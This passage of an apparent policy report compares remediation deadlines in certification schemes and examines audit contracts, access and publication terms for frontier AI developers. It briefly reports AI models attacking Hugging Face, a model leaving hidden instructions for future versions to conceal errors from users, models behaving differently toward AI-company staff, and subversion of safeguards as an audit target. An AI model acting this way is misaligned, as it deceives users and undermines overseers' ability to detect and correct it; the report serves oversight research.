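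The contractor also has a short period in which to contest a result or complete a fix. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the assessor may re-evaluate an unmet requirement during the assessment and for ten business days afterwards. The contractor must produce additional evidence before the assessor delivers the report, and the change must not weaken any requirement already marked as met.

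Within 180 days of receiving conditional status, the contractor must fix every gap in the plan, and a private assessment firm authorised under the programme must check the fixes in a "closeout" assessment and enter the result in a government database. The closeout covers only the requirements in the plan. A contractor that got its conditional status by assessing itself also does its own closeout, so nobody independent checks either the gaps or the fixes.

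*Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification*, the relevant part of the defence purchasing rules, treats a conditional status as current for no more than 180 days. During that time the contractor can win new work, but officials must look up its status before awarding a contract (Federal Register, 2025).

If the contractor misses the deadline, its status expires automatically. It is then ineligible for further contracts that require the same or a higher level until it earns a new status. The department can use its ordinary remedies for breach on contracts already under way. It can also send its own assessors at any time, and their result overrides an existing status.

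The rules at the two other levels vary with the stakes. At Level 1, which covers only basic safeguards, a contractor can't defer anything. At Level 3, which covers the most sensitive work, government assessors do the assessment and the closeout. Contractors at this level can never defer certain requirements, including a security operations centre and an incident response team. The public can't see a contractor's open gaps at any level.

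These rules have not been repealed, but the department has stopped requiring outside assessment. On 13 July 2026, the Department of War's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), suspended the programme's second phase, which would have made third-party certification far more common from 10 November. Self-assessment and the duty to protect the data continue. Contracts that already require third-party certification will have that requirement removed, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity*.

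The main complaint was cost. A five-person company testified that it was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and fixes, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked contractors for their views, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department's chief information officer also wanted the programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. The suspension was still in force in mid-November.

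There is little evidence yet about how many contractors would meet the 180-day deadline, but there is some about what companies do when the buyer stops insisting on certification. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports on a summer 2026 survey of contractors by Redspin, an assessment firm. In the survey, 78.2% were continuing towards certification or already had it, and 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. Redspin sells assessments, and contractors who dislike them may have ignored its survey, so the true share that slowed down could well be higher. Large contractors may have kept some pressure on their own suppliers, since only 23.3% of them said they were relaxing the requirement, although another 39.5% hadn't decided.

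### Airlines and the IATA audit

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, has run its Operational Safety Audit since 2003. Auditors compare an airline with hundreds of standards and recommended practices for flying, maintenance, cabin safety and other operations. IATA calls a departure from a standard a "finding" and a departure from a recommended practice an "observation". An airline must close every finding before IATA adds the airline to the public register, but it can leave observations open indefinitely.

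IATA thus fixes the severity of a gap in advance, when it writes "shall" or "should" into the manual. The auditor and the airline can still dispute whether the airline meets a standard, but they have less room to dispute how serious a failure is. This is an advantage over a scheme in which an auditor paid by the client grades each gap. The disadvantage is that a trivial departure from a standard blocks registration just as a dangerous one does.

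An airline has traditionally had 12 months from the closing meeting of its first audit to close its findings. An airline already on the register has to close them before its 24-month registration expires. A written plan isn't normally enough, because the auditor wants evidence that the airline has put the fix into practice. But for a few designated standards, IATA has counted an airline as conforming while it carries out an approved plan and can show progress. Since 2023 IATA has been moving airlines to a risk-based audit, which focuses on each airline's main risks and also judges how mature its safety processes are.

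An airline that doesn't close its findings stays off IATA's safety audit register or drops out of it. This matters commercially because IATA requires registration for membership, and many airlines require it of partners whose flights they sell under their own names. Outsiders can check whether an airline is registered, but they need its permission to read the audit report.

IATA reported about 0.9 accidents per million flights for registered airlines in 2024 and about 1.7 for the rest. The audit may explain only part of this difference. Registered airlines are on average richer, fly newer aircraft and operate under stronger regulators, and safe airlines find it easier to register. The figures also can't show how much of the difference comes from closing findings and how much from airlines knowing that an auditor is coming.

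### Garment factories and the Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that the unions could enforce through binding arbitration. More than 200 brands eventually joined. The Accord's engineers inspected roughly 1,600 factories. Factory owners did not choose or pay these inspectors; the brands paid for the inspections through fees that rose with the amount they bought from Bangladesh.

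The Accord's engineers looked for structural, fire and electrical hazards. For each factory, they and the owner agreed on a corrective action plan that listed every hazard with its repair and deadline. Deadlines varied because removing a lock from an exit gate might take a day, while strengthening the columns of an eight-storey building could need months of engineering studies before work started. The engineers returned regularly to check the repairs, and the plans distinguished repairs the owner had reported from those an engineer had verified.

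If the engineers thought a building might collapse, they immediately told the owner, the workers' representatives and the brands, and the factory had to stop work in all or part of the building. The brands had to require the owner to keep paying the workers for up to six months while a factory was closed for repairs. Without this pay, workers would have had a good reason to hide cracks from the inspectors.

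The 2013 agreement gave the engineers two weeks to write an inspection report and at most six weeks to publish it with the repair plan. Anyone could then look up a factory by name and see which of its hazards were still unfixed. None of the three other schemes does this. Publication let unions and campaigners press brands as well as factory owners. In 2015, for example, labour groups used the published plans to show that many of H&M's favoured suppliers were behind schedule and that more than half still lacked adequate fire exits.

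An owner who didn't carry out the repairs got a notice, then a warning, and finally lost the business of every brand in the Accord. More than a hundred factories lost the brands' business this way. The brands also had to negotiate commercial terms that made the repairs affordable for owners. Unions took two brands to arbitration for failing to make their suppliers repair their factories on time, and both cases settled, one for $2.3 million.

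The Accord got most hazards fixed, but far behind schedule. Four years after it began, factories had fixed a little over three quarters of the hazards found in the first inspections. The share reached about 85% in mid-2018, when the original five years ended, and about 90% in 2019. But in mid-2018 fewer than 200 of the roughly 1,600 factories had fixed everything on their original list, and a factory that had fixed 85% of its hazards could still lack a working fire alarm.

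Most factories missed deadlines, partly because some owners were unwilling to make repairs. Bangladesh also had too few engineers who could assess old buildings, owners had to import certified fire doors and alarm equipment, and brands and owners argued about who would pay. Cheap repairs such as removing locks from gates were done quickly, while fire alarms and structural work lagged for years. If the brands had applied the final sanction to every late factory, they would have had to leave most of their suppliers, so they tolerated delays while work continued. With so many factories late, the deadlines lost much of their force, but the published plans did make the delays visible.

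Since 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, has carried out the inspections. Factory owners sit on its board alongside brands and unions, which gives the inspected companies a say they didn't have under the original Accord.

### The rules side by side

| | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | CMMC Level 2 | IATA audit | Bangladesh Accord (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of finding | Major and minor nonconformities | Unmet requirements worth 1, 3 or 5 points | Findings (standards) and observations (recommended practices) | Structural, fire and electrical hazards, with a separate rule for immediate danger |
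| Time allowed | Major: 6 months after stage 2, or until expiry at renewal. Minor: up to the certification body | 180 days | Traditionally 12 months at a first audit, or until expiry at renewal | A separate date for each hazard |
| Who verifies the fix | Certification body | Authorised assessment firm, or the contractor after a self-assessment | Auditor | The Accord's engineers |
| What a company can't defer | Major nonconformities, at certification and renewal | Anything worth more than 1 point (with one exception) and six named requirements | Findings, apart from a few standards with approved plans | Immediate danger |
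| When time runs out | New stage 2 audit, or the certificate lapses | Status expires and new contracts stop | No registration | Warnings, then loss of all the brands' business |
| What the public can see | Whether a certificate is valid | Nothing about open gaps | Whether an airline is registered | Every hazard and the state of its repair |

### The certified factory in Karachi

All of these rules apply only to problems that someone has recorded. On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety. RINA, an Italian certification body, had issued it based on an audit by a local subcontractor.

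Many of the victims died because they couldn't get out. Exits were locked, bars covered the windows, and a wooden mezzanine the owners had added burned and collapsed. A court in Pakistan later found that arsonists had started the fire, and sentenced two men to death in 2020. RINA has denied responsibility. But the arson doesn't explain the locked exits, and a competent fire inspection should have found the barred windows and the mezzanine, since the owners couldn't have installed either overnight.

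SA8000 auditors also distinguish major from minor nonconformities, and a factory with an open major one shouldn't get a certificate. Ali Enterprises got one, so the auditors evidently hadn't recorded the locked exits and barred windows as an open major nonconformity. Stricter deadlines for repairs wouldn't have helped, because no deadline was running. The auditors either failed to detect the hazards or were unwilling to record what they saw.

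KiK, the German discount chain that bought most of the factory's output, said after the fire that a 2007 audit had found defects in fire protection and that an audit at the end of 2011 had recorded them as fixed. If so, either the repairs were inadequate when the auditor accepted them or the factory later undid them. In both cases, a scheme that counts closed findings would have treated this as a success.

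Rules about open findings can make detection worse. In the toy model of disclosure, a severe consequence gave the developer a reason to stay silent, and it can give the auditor one too. An auditor who records a major nonconformity delays a paying client's certificate and risks losing that client to a more lenient competitor. Heavier consequences for severe findings increase the temptation to call them minor or leave them out. The Bangladesh Accord largely avoided this problem because the brands paid the engineers and the unions could read the reports. Strict rules for open findings are only worth having if auditors have enough time and access to find problems and can record them without losing income.

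### What carries over to AI

The four schemes can penalize a lapse heavily because they control a certificate, a place on a register, or contracts that the company needs. An auditor that a developer invites in before a release has much less leverage, because customers do not automatically leave if the developer launches without the auditor's approval.

A developer that wants to tell banks and hospitals about its audit needs a statement from the auditor, who can make it conditional and give it an expiry date. This sanction is fairly weak against a developer whose customers don't ask about audits. It becomes stronger if a few large buyers require the statement in their contracts, as the clothing brands did with repairs. The suspension of CMMC's second phase is a warning that a scheme dependent on one powerful buyer can lose most of its force when that buyer changes its mind.

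CMMC's conditional status still looks like the best model to copy. It lets a company go ahead with small gaps but lists the gaps that nobody may defer. At its best, it also has an outsider check the repairs. The status expires on a known date unless the repairs pass. Automatic expiry is especially useful in a voluntary audit because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether to withdraw its statement while under pressure from its client.

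CMMC's points system would work less well for AI audits, because it depends on a settled list of 110 requirements with agreed weights, and AI developers have no such list. Adding up points also works best when each gap causes harm on its own. Three minor gaps in an AI developer's safeguards could together be serious, if a user can get past a weak filter, the account review is slow, and the logs don't show what happened. The scoring has the same weakness when applied to defence contractors, but they have more experience of which gaps are dangerous together.

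AI systems also change much faster than the things these schemes inspect, such as fire doors in a factory. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and the users' behaviour all change. They propose that findings come with explicit conditions under which they are valid, and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The same should apply to closed findings, because an auditor's confirmation of a fix may no longer be reliable if the developer updates the model a week later.

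This is also a reason not to copy CMMC's closeout, which covers only the requirements in the plan. A contractor that adds an entry log to its building is unlikely to break its encryption, but a developer that retrains a model to refuse dangerous requests more often may well change how the model behaves elsewhere, so the auditor has to test more than the original problem.

The nearest AI equivalent of these schemes is the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). These guidelines call for auditors to verify that a developer has a corrective action plan tied to the findings, that the plan prioritizes high risks, and that accountable people have approved it. Auditors should also confirm that remediated models were retested, under adversarial conditions where appropriate. These requirements are sensible, and the retesting requirement suits AI better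 than anything in ISO/IEC 17021-1. But the remediation control lacks the most forceful parts of the established schemes, because it sets no fixed deadline and no consequence for a developer whose plan runs late.

The periods in the older schemes would be a poor guide for findings about a particular model. If major models appear roughly every 110 days, a developer with 180 days to fix a model could replace it before the deadline and carry the same problem into the next one. Six months is a more plausible outer limit for findings about the company, such as the nine-day queue or the product manager's power to loosen the filter, because these problems don't disappear with a new model and fixing them may require hiring people or changing who makes decisions. But the coding model could have been on sale for nearly all of those six months, so a developer that relies on such a period also needs some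 way to protect the public while the finding is open.

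## Agreeing the auditor, the access and the timetable

An auditor can report an open finding only if it was able to discover the problem and is free to record it. Both depend on the contract it signs with the developer before the work starts. The contract settles who chooses and pays the auditor, what the audit covers, what the auditor may see, whom it may talk to, who controls publication, who resolves disputes and when each step is due.

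Four organisations are going to examine OpenAI's models from inside the company, and some have described their terms, so outsiders can now see more of such contracts than before. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four on 16 November 2026. The table combines accounts of their work from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

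| Assessor | What it examines | Paid by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Yes |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that show how a model works internally | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and possibly OpenAI's monitoring systems | No, but it may accept computing credits |
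| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own safety evaluations after training are good enough | No, but it may accept computing credits |

OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. None of the four jobs is a full audit of the company, but Transluce hopes to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

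An auditor chosen and paid by its client has a reason to be lenient, as the certification schemes showed. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Many factories there already had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions, and each picked its own auditor and paid it directly.

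The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They moved about half of the factories, chosen at random, to a new system with four changes:

- Factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Independent teams went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
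- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the legal limit. For particulates, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit when the true share was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories they audited also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in emissions, with most of the fall coming from the worst polluters.

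This evidence is unusually strong because factories were assigned to the new system at random. It shows that honest reports can lead to fixes as well as better information. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show the effect of each one. The audits were also compulsory, and the results went to a regulator that could punish factories. Honest reports might have changed much less if the factories had been free to ignore them.

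A voluntary AI audit could copy most of the package, with some changes:

- **Assignment.** A developer could agree in advance to a pool of, say, five qualified auditors, and an outside body could then draw one by lot. The developer could reject an auditor only for a stated conflict of interest. The pool would be small, since few organisations can do this work, but even a draw from three would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.
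- **Payment.** Developers could pay into a common fund that pays auditors at fixed rates. If the industry ran the fund, auditors might still hesitate to upset the industry as a whole, but they would depend less on any one client.
- **Back-checks.** A second team could repeat a random tenth of the tests and reread the same records. This works well for a claim that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. It works less well for judging whether a company's decision-making is sound, because two honest auditors may disagree.

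Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy, because a second team can measure few things in an AI audit as exactly as it can measure smoke from a chimney.

OpenAI's current practice differs noticeably from this model. The company chooses its assessors and, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), offers to pay all of them, whatever their results. That rule prevents the most obvious form of pressure, but an assessor may still want to be hired again. METR and Transluce avoid this problem by taking no fee. Their approach may be hard to extend to every major release because someone else has to pay for the work.

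Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Outside help with debugging is valuable, but a customer should not treat it as an independent audit.

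Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is unclear how this will apply to Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

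The contract should also limit the developer's control over individual auditors. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a developer could also use an unexplained refusal to keep out a known critic. The developer should have to give the auditor a written reason for any refusal.

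Even well-chosen auditors may become less critical after months in the company's office. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that auditors who go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls embedding auditors this way a recipe for "cultural capture". Krywko interviewed both for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Rotating some of the team and having colleagues outside the company review the team's conclusions would probably help, though the auditors would lose some of the familiarity that makes embedding useful.

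### Scope and the four Assurance Levels

The scope should name the claims under audit, the models and parts of the company the auditor will examine, and the period covered. Apollo's agreement is fairly precise about the claims. Its team will assess four claims about subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the rules and safeguards that keep it under human control. The claims are that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests fail to provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

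A precise scope makes an audit feasible but leaves things out. If the contract for the coding model covers only the filter, an auditor who hears about the nine-day queue of suspicious accounts may have no right to investigate it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge and to set their own criteria instead of merely validating the company's. A contract could allow this by reserving perhaps a fifth of the auditor's time for unforeseen questions.

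A scope limitation is anything within the scope that the auditor couldn't assess for lack of access, time or evidence. The report should list scope limitations separately from the findings. Otherwise a customer may assume that the auditor examined a safeguard and found nothing wrong, when the auditor never examined it.

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table lists what a reader still seems to have to take on trust at each level.

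| Level | What the auditor can do | What the reader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Speak mainly to the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The company's information is accurate, and the rest of the company works as claimed |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The company has not hidden or altered evidence in ways that ordinary checks would miss |
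| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company | No serious deception has got past the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | The auditor is competent and honest, and its conclusions still apply |

In the coding example, an AAL-1 auditor might test the filter and ask the developer which customers are exempt from it. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare the developer's list with the system's records. At AAL-4, the auditor would also need strong evidence that the records were complete and that the developer wasn't running an unrecorded copy of the model.

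The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no current audit can fully rule out deliberate deception. Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit if developers took up the recommendations. But the levels discourage overselling, because an auditor that states its level also admits what it couldn't rule out.

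### What the auditor may see

Apollo will see code and datasets relevant to subversion, along with the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning traces and rewards. It can also query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, or because of security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

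Apollo may have trouble checking whether OpenAI keeps that promise. Intellectual property at an AI company is a broad category that includes details of training, which are among the company's most valuable secrets and among the most relevant to safety. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains why evaluators want training data and logs by citing John Steidley of Palisade Research, who argues that an outsider needs such records to establish whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown.

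Developers can let auditors check secret material without handing it over. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. AI systems could also summarize or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. Reading on the premises looks safer for now, because an auditor who relies on a summary also has to trust the system that wrote it.

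Access to records is of little use to auditors without time to read them. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated on site. They initially had two days, and later visits brought the total to six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A contract should therefore specify how many working days and which search tools the auditors will have, as well as which documents they can see.

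Transluce has a good way of handling access requests that nobody anticipated. Its team can ask OpenAI for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what the team asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected the conclusions.

The auditor should also use the model as an ordinary customer would. Transluce researchers reported in August that models adapt their behaviour to who they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. An auditor who works only through a company account might therefore get a slightly flattering picture of how the model treats everyone else.

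### Who may speak to the auditor

Chiodo argues that a million documents can be as useless as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Staff can tell an auditor which documents matter and which official procedures nobody follows.

Apollo can suggest which OpenAI employees to talk to, but OpenAI selects them. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't yet on the approved list.

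Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose the same terms applied to the coding model, and an engineer told the auditor that the filter was off for one group of large customers. The auditor could publish this if it found the setting in the system's records. Otherwise, it would have to ask the developer for an attestation, and the developer might guess who had told the auditor, especially if only ten people were on the approved list.

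Requiring some confirmation makes sense because employees can be mistaken or describe a problem that was already fixed, and an auditor shouldn't publish a serious accusation based on one casual remark. But the auditor can check a remark without revealing its source. It could ask for the filter settings of every large customer instead of asking whether the engineer was right. Private interviews would also help, and METR proposed in October that developers allow them.

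The contract should let employees approach the auditor without asking a manager, and forbid retaliation against anyone who speaks to the auditor in good faith. These terms probably do more to encourage candour than a long list of approved interviewees, since the person who knows about a problem may not be on the list.

### Who controls publication

OpenAI's earlier terms gave it nearly complete control over what assessors could disclose. The contract excerpts it published in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work. They also treat the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy and had approved several reports. But an assessor that signed such a contract couldn't tell the public about a serious finding left unfixed in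 an unreleased model unless OpenAI agreed.

The new terms are better. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and whether subversion is detectable. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

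OpenAI can't make Apollo change a conclusion, but its redactions can leave readers unable to check it. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A contract could reduce this problem by letting a third party read the full report and confirm that each redaction fits an agreed category.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The same term would seriously restrict an audit before release, because the model isn't public yet. An auditor that found a severe problem a month before launch could tell the company but not the public, at least until the launch.

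Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions it worked under. A common format should make assessments easier to compare, because each assessor now describes its contract in its own way and may leave out an awkward term.

Developers also want time to fix findings before anyone publishes them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI included this request among the seven principles it proposed for assessors in September. The request is reasonable when publication would help attackers exploit a weakness. But if the auditor may publish only after the fix, a developer can delay publication by delaying the fix, so the contract needs a date after which the auditor may publish even if the fix isn't finished.

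### Who settles disputes

Transluce first takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then raise them with OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee receives the complete, unredacted findings.

This gives the assessor a way around an unhelpful manager and ensures that some directors know what the public version omits. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee still belongs to the organisation that controls the company under assessment. The Bangladesh Accord went further by using binding arbitration. AI audits could use a faster version, in which the two sides agree in advance on an outside arbitrator who must rule within, say, five working days. Speed matters because a three-week argument about access could use up most of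 the testing period.

The contract should also say what happens if the dispute isn't resolved in time. The simplest rule is for the auditor to record a scope limitation and explain the disagreement, so that the developer can't get a clean report by stalling.

### The September pledges of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and a right to publish. He reserved the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings because they were unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" at his company.

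Anthropic has largely kept its promise for one evaluator. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

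| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | Employees selected by OpenAI, with a procedure for adding others |
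| Publication | No company veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports with independent conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can question publicly | Confidential information, including supporting evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and so far only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

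The tiers could be a sensible way to build trust, but readers learn little from "Anthropic has independent evaluators" unless they also know the tier. Anthropic itself also chose METR, so it has copied none of the Gujarat reforms. Reuters had reported earlier that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

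OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and was later one of three safety employees the company fired. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

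Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what is being investigated. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. Both points have some merit, and a company could reasonably want to start with a six-week pilot before it lets outsiders read everything. But Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and gave METR considerably more access within five weeks of its pledge, so the lack of standards can't fully explain the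 difference.

### Which version of the model to test

Until recently, developers mostly called in outsiders shortly before launch, when training was over. That is too late to prevent harm during testing or internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Training can also teach a model to hide bad behaviour, which a test of the finished model may then miss. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An auditor with access to checkpoints and training records has a better chance of seeing when such behaviour began and what rewarded it.

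Problems found late also take more work to fix. If an auditor discovers halfway through training that the rewards encourage cheating, the developer can change them, but a week before launch the developer may have to repeat months of training or rely on a filter that hides the problem.

Testing only early versions has the opposite weakness, because the results may not apply to the version the public uses. Between a checkpoint and the public release, a developer may train the model further, change its instructions, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter. The early testers of GPT-4 never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

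A good contract therefore requires both. This is practical, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The contract should define the released configuration as the model together with its filters, instructions, tools and customer exemptions. In the coding example, a test of the final model would still mislead if the filter was on for the auditor but off for the large customers. The developer should also tell the auditor about every change made after testing began.

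### A ten-week calendar

Suppose the developer of the coding model wants to launch it in ten weeks. The auditor has already examined parts of the company during training, and a launch candidate is ready. The following calendar leaves time for one round of fixes.

| Week | Auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Tests the model and safeguards, reads records and interviews staff | Gives access and logs every change |
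| 5 | Delivers written findings | Assigns each finding to a named person |
| 6–7 | Answers questions about the findings | Makes the fixes |
| 8 | Retests the fixes in the configuration meant for release | Stops changing that configuration |
| 9 | Sends a draft for factual checking and finishes the report | Corrects factual errors and requests redactions |
| 10 | Explains the report to the people deciding | Decides on the release |

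The factual check in week 9 needs clear limits. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. The auditor should correct the report if the developer points out that the queue was eight days long instead of nine, but should be free to disagree if the developer argues that an eight-day queue isn't serious. A written record of every requested change would make it easier to tell factual corrections from pressure to change the conclusions.

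A ten-week audit is long by industry standards. The 30 days in the June executive order would end on the second day of week 5, while the auditor is writing up its findings. If major models appear about every 110 days, ten weeks is 64% of the time between them. A developer is unlikely to leave a finished model idle for that long, so the auditor should start with the parts that are ready early.

### What a two-week slip costs

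In week 5 the auditor reports the disabled filter, the nine-day queue and the product manager's power to loosen the filter without anyone else's approval. The developer fixes everything except the queue within days. The engineers planned to finish the tool that automatically suspends suspicious accounts in week 7, but they finish it at the end of week 9.

| | On schedule | Late fix, same launch date | Late fix, later launch |
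|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes ready | End of week 7 | End of week 9 | End of week 9 |
| Retest | Week 8 | Week 10, if at all | Week 10 |
| Factual check and report | Week 9 | After the decision | Week 11 |
| Decision | Week 10 | Week 10 | Week 12 |

If the developer keeps its launch date, three weeks of work have to fit into one. The auditor could spend week 10 on the retest, but the developer would then decide using results that nobody had checked for errors. Without the retest, the developer would rely on its own engineers' word that the tool works. The late fix therefore uses up the time for independent checking first, because testing is already over and the launch date hasn't moved.

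If the developer moves the decision to week 12, it keeps all the checks but loses two weeks of sales. The audit then lasts 84 days, or 76% of the time between major models. A competitor might launch first, and everyone involved will know that only the retest is delaying the release of a finished product.

Delays of this kind can be fairly likely even when each fix is unlikely to run late. If a developer has five fixes to make, each with an independent 10% chance of running late, the chance that at least one is late is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the same engineers work on all five, delays will tend to occur together, which makes it somewhat less likely that any fix is late but means that several may be late at once.

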